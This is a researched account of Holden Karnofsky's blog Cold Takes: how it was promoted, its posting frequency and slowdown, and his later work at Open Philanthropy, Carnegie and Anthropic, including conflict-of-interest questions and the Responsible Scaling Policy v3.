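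The 5 October episode of Ezra Klein's New York Times show had a more general audience. Klein introduced the blog as "real mind expanding stuff" and warned listeners that the episode would go to some very strange places. He found some of the predictions hard to believe but thought it was good to be willing to consider a wider range of futures.

The Ezra Klein Show episode was well suited to the readers Karnofsky wanted. It appeared in podcast apps as *Do we actually know how much good our charitable donations do?*, and the conversation began with GiveWell and malaria nets before moving on to AI. Someone who listened to hear about charity would also have heard about the most important century, and would have found the series at the top of the list of things mentioned.

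Essays sometimes reached more readers than Karnofsky expected. In November 2021 someone with about a million Twitter followers shared "Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny", which compares different ways of helping the world to what people might do aboard a ship. The essay had reminded him of advances in government on pirate ships, which Karnofsky wrote was "not exactly what I was going for, but OK!"

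Later interviewers also recommended the blog. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* called it one of the most interesting on the internet, and Clearer Thinking still directed listeners to it after Karnofsky joined Anthropic.

Many of the people who promoted Cold Takes already had ties to effective altruism. Klein told listeners that the movement had influenced him for five or six years and that he gave much of his money through GiveWell. Their praise is therefore weak evidence of what people without such ties thought of the blog, though their audiences must have included many such people.

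One of those listeners later reviewed the series on LessWrong, under Karnofsky's roadmap. The reviewer had found the series through Klein's podcast, before becoming a LessWrong reader, and until then had thought that AI was a long way off and would matter only moderately. The series "basically swayed" the reviewer towards expecting transformative AI within a few decades, and was part of the reason they became an AI alignment researcher. The reviewer guessed that there were others like them, given the size of Klein's audience, but readers who were unconvinced had little reason to write a review.

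## How often did posts appear, and why did they stop?

When Karnofsky announced Cold Takes on the EA Forum, he expected to publish one long piece and a couple of shorter ones each week for at least the first few months, and he kept almost exactly to that schedule. In August 2026 the blog's front page listed 103 posts, a third of them from before October 2021.

| Period | Posts | Posts per week | Total reading time (minutes) |
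|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July to September 2021 | 34 | 3.0 | 295 |
| October to December 2021 | 30 | 2.3 | 292 |
| January to March 2022 | 21 | 1.6 | 190 |
| April to June 2022 | 5 | 0.4 | 94 |
| July to September 2022 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| October to December 2022 | 4 | 0.3 | 101 |
| January to March 2023 | 7 | 0.5 | 140 |
| April to December 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| January to March 2024 | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| April 2024 to August 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

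The list includes 64 posts from 2021, 31 from 2022, seven from 2023 and one from 2024. It gives each post's month and day but not the year, though the order makes the years clear. It leaves out some supplementary pages, such as the introduction to the "most important century" series, so the table slightly undercounts what Karnofsky put on the site.

Karnofsky usually published long posts on Tuesdays and shorter ones later in the week. He posted on each of the first 29 Tuesdays, from the launch to 25 January 2022, and 25 of those Tuesdays had a post that takes at least 11 minutes to read. He first missed a Tuesday on 1 February, when "Future-proof ethics" came out a day late. Until March 2022, no gap between posts was longer than eight days.

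### Running through the backlog

This was a lot of writing for someone also running a large grantmaker. Karnofsky's figures for a typical 15-page draft add up to 11 hours, not counting research or revisions. He kept up the pace by writing most posts at least a month ahead and publishing from a stock of drafts.

A backlog lets a blog appear more often than its author can write, until the drafts run out. Karnofsky never said how many he had, but an invented example shows the effect. He published 82 posts in the 34 weeks before his announcement of a slowdown, or about 2.4 a week. If he had been finishing only 1.5 a week, he would have needed this many drafts in reserve:

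$$(2.4 - 1.5) \times 34 \approx 31$$

On 9 March 2022, Karnofsky announced in *Programming note* that he would post "somewhat less frequently for a while." He had gone through much but not all of his backlog, so keeping up the old pace would have meant spending more time on new posts. He wanted that time for some "thorny, important-seeming questions" about making the best of the most important century.

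Karnofsky named three things he would probably post fairly soon: the reader survey, another dialogue on ethics and his advice on wicked problems. All three appeared within five weeks. After that, the blog slowed down much more than "somewhat". The next post came 58 days later, and gaps of 67 and 85 days followed later in the year. He published 19 posts in the year after the note, or about 0.4 a week.

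Posts after the note were longer, averaging 19 minutes of reading compared with nine before it, because Karnofsky had largely given up the short posts of links and asides. The number of posts per week fell by about 85%, but total reading time per week fell less, by about 70%.

### The questions he wanted to work on

The note linked to Karnofsky's EA Forum essay *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022), in which he argued that a shortage of good research was holding back efforts to prepare for transformative AI. He wrote that funders had money but did not know enough to spend it well.

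His leading example was how hard it will be to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. If there were good arguments that this will be very hard, funders could spend heavily on spreading them and getting AI developers to cooperate. If there were good arguments that it won't be, funders could help the countries and companies most likely to use the technology wisely, perhaps even by speeding up their work. These plans conflict, so a funder who guesses wrong could do harm.

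Karnofsky also asked more practical questions about alignment, such as which experiments would show how hard the problem is and what result would deserve a $1 billion prize. On strategy, he asked how to compare possible futures, what a realistic good outcome would look like, and what a company or government should do when close to building transformative AI. He also asked which uses of AI will first change the world, whether the change will come suddenly, and how funders should invest in the meantime. He thought even a modest answer to the last question could matter a lot. Funders who cared about the long-term future had tens of billions of dollars, so one extra percentage point of return a year could be worth more than $1 billion over a decade.

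Karnofsky spent much of the essay trying to recruit people. He estimated that fewer than 20 people at organisations of any size were working full-time on questions like these. He thought a talented generalist with no background in AI could become one of the 25 most broadly knowledgeable people on alignment within a year. He also disagreed with effective altruists who believed the most creative people should look for an important cause that nobody had noticed. He thought the movement had found its main causes very early, and that the questions on his list were at least as interesting.

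He suggested that readers test themselves in stages and give up if any stage went badly. First, they would imagine a full day of work on one question, then read enough to get started, then take a day off and see whether they managed two hours of solid work. Those who did could try four weeks, aiming for at least 60 productive hours, and then several months. He expected most people to stop by the one-day trial.

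The essay helps explain why the blog slowed down before Karnofsky changed jobs. He had used Cold Takes to explain to newcomers why this century might matter so much, but he thought the people already convinced did not know what to do. Some of his work on what to do later appeared on the blog, for instance in "Racing through a minefield".

### A leave of absence

Posting picked up briefly that winter, when Karnofsky published the sequel to the "most important century" series. He posted seven times in the first quarter of 2023, with about three-quarters as much text as in the same quarter of 2022. Regular posting ended with the last of these posts, on Bing Chat, on 28 February 2023.

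Five days earlier, he had announced a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy, beginning on 8 March. He planned to be away for about three months, possibly longer, to try working directly on AI safety. He wanted to start with safety standards, under which AI companies would test their systems for dangerous abilities and agree not to build or release any that were too risky. Companies would adopt the standards voluntarily at first, and governments might later make them compulsory. He said he was making the change because he thought transformative AI might arrive within the decade, which he considered less likely than not but "too likely for my comfort", and because he had always hoped to help build several organisations instead of running one indefinitely.

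Karnofsky and his colleagues had been preparing for his leave for more than a year, and they told Open Philanthropy's staff about it on 20 January. He published the last four posts of the sequel between 25 January and 24 February. He may well have wanted to finish the series before he left, though he does not seem to have said so.

Karnofsky never returned as co-CEO. In *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) announced on 27 July that he would stay on as director of AI strategy and work exclusively on AI. His blog, which covered ethics, economic history and sports, had less and less to do with his job.

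### One more post

Karnofsky returned to Cold Takes on 18 January 2024, after a gap of 324 days, with *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*. He began, "Yes, this is my first post in almost a year," and said that the blog was no longer a priority but that he would still post occasionally.

About two years earlier, he had written that it was hard to point readers to concrete ways of helping. He wrote this post because he thought this was changing. He recommended jobs at the UK AI Safety Institute, fellowships leading to policy work in Washington, and roles at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He chose organisations with a strong focus on AI and at least ten openings on the 80,000 Hours job board. He also added METR, a smaller group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, because he advised it and knew it well. Many of the jobs involved the kind of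 standards he had gone on leave to develop.

In a footnote, Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He added that he had listed the three AI companies by number of employees, which put Anthropic last, and that he was not involved in hiring at any of the organisations. The disclosure was sufficient, but he was still recommending jobs at a company in which his family had a stake.

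Karnofsky expected to write more posts like this as the opportunities grew. That June, he updated the post with a link inviting readers to join an 80,000 Hours list of people interested in such jobs. No further post had appeared by August 2026. By then, according to the blog's About page, he didn't expect "many or any new pieces" but thought a lot of the old ones were worth reading.

### Carnegie and Anthropic

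On 29 April 2024 Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) explained that he was no longer much involved in grantmaking, but that people could easily assume he was, and that his marriage added to the confusion. He also wanted to discuss AI with people outside his usual circles. In *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, Berger (2024) credited him with doing more than anyone else to shape Open Philanthropy's culture and views, partly through "countless blog posts".

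Under the announcement, a reader named Adam Scholl objected that the conflict of interest seemed more alarming if Karnofsky was going to influence national policy. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if the world paused AI development. Karnofsky replied that his wife had no plans to give up all her shares, that this was her decision, and that the shares carried important voting rights. He added that selling them would not make him impartial, because he would still be married to the company's president. He pointed out that he had publicly said the world would pause AI if it were up to him. He also thought the policies he supported would lower the value of the shares, if they affected it at all, but he did not expect everyone to find this reassuring.

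The conflict soon became more direct. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, reported that Karnofsky had joined the company in January 2025. Anthropic had not announced the hire, but he had updated his LinkedIn profile and the company confirmed it to Fortune. He works mainly on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company will test its models and guard against their dangers as they become more capable. He says he began spending a lot of time advising Anthropic on the policy about a year after the company adopted it, which would have been around autumn 2024, while he was still at Carnegie.

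In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky said he advised Anthropic on preparing for risks from advanced AI. He reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and also worked on which dangers to plan for and how secure the company's systems should be. He said he joined partly because nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked, so he had little to lose by working for an AI company. A biography at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center still listed him in that position in May 2026. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed ahead of its public share sale, listed Daniela Amodei as both president and chairperson of the board.

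In August 2026, 19 months after Karnofsky joined Anthropic, the Cold Takes About page still described him as a visiting scholar at Carnegie and did not mention Anthropic. He probably last updated that description in 2024. A new reader could therefore read his essays on AI companies without learning from the page that he worked for one.

### What he wrote instead

Karnofsky kept writing after February 2023, but for other readers. Apart from the January 2024 post, LessWrong lists seven pieces by him from the next 16 months, none of which appeared on the blog.

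| Date | Piece on LessWrong | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2023 | Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty | 22 |
| 14 March | Success without dignity: a nearcasting story of avoiding catastrophe by luck | 15 |
| 26 May | Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards | 11 |
| 6 June | A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI) | 14 |
| 2 August | 3 levels of threat obfuscation | 7 |
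| 27 October | We're Not Ready: thoughts on "pausing" and responsible scaling policies | 8 |
| 20 June 2024 | Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries | 1 |

Karnofsky was also publishing less. By LessWrong's reading-time estimates, which are usually lower than those on Cold Takes, the last 11 regular blog posts take 167 minutes to read, and he had published them in three months. The seven later pieces take 78 minutes altogether, and almost half of that comes from two long pieces he posted during the first week of his leave. A change of audience therefore explains only part of why the blog posts stopped. He had moved into a job that involved less public writing, and much of what he still wrote was too specialised for Cold Takes.

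At Carnegie, Karnofsky wrote for people in government and international affairs. In September 2024, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed that companies and governments agree in advance on what they will do if AI becomes dangerously capable, so that they could prepare for the risk without slowing technology that might turn out to be harmless. Three months later, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) suggested six abilities that might call for such commitments. The following week, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (Karnofsky, 2024) argued that safety practices should develop the way AI products do, through early release and repeated improvement.

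In 2025 he seems to have explained his views mostly in interviews. An August episode of Clearer Thinking revisited questions from the blog, such as whether economic growth can last and whether researchers have already found the easy ideas. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he named 39 projects he wanted people to work on, a list much like those he had once expected to keep posting on Cold Takes.

Karnofsky returned to long public essays on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he defended the changes and took significant responsibility for them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance institute GovAI, also credits him with leading the work. The most disputed change was a move away from firm commitments, which many people had understood as a promise that Anthropic would pause unilaterally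 if it could not make its models safe enough.

Karnofsky argued that such commitments are hard to get right years in advance. Anthropic's leaders thought that within two years its models might become capable enough that the old policy would require protection against government-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing or doing something nearly as drastic, and he expected other companies to carry on regardless. He also thought the old rules made honest risk assessment harder, because admitting that a model had become dangerous would have enormous harmful consequences. He acknowledged that people who distrust AI companies want their promises to be as rigid as possible. He has a stake in the company, which makes his argument for flexibility harder to accept.

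The essay is long and personal, like many Cold Takes posts, but Karnofsky assumed its readers already knew about Anthropic's announcement. He posted it on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and it was not on Cold Takes six months later.
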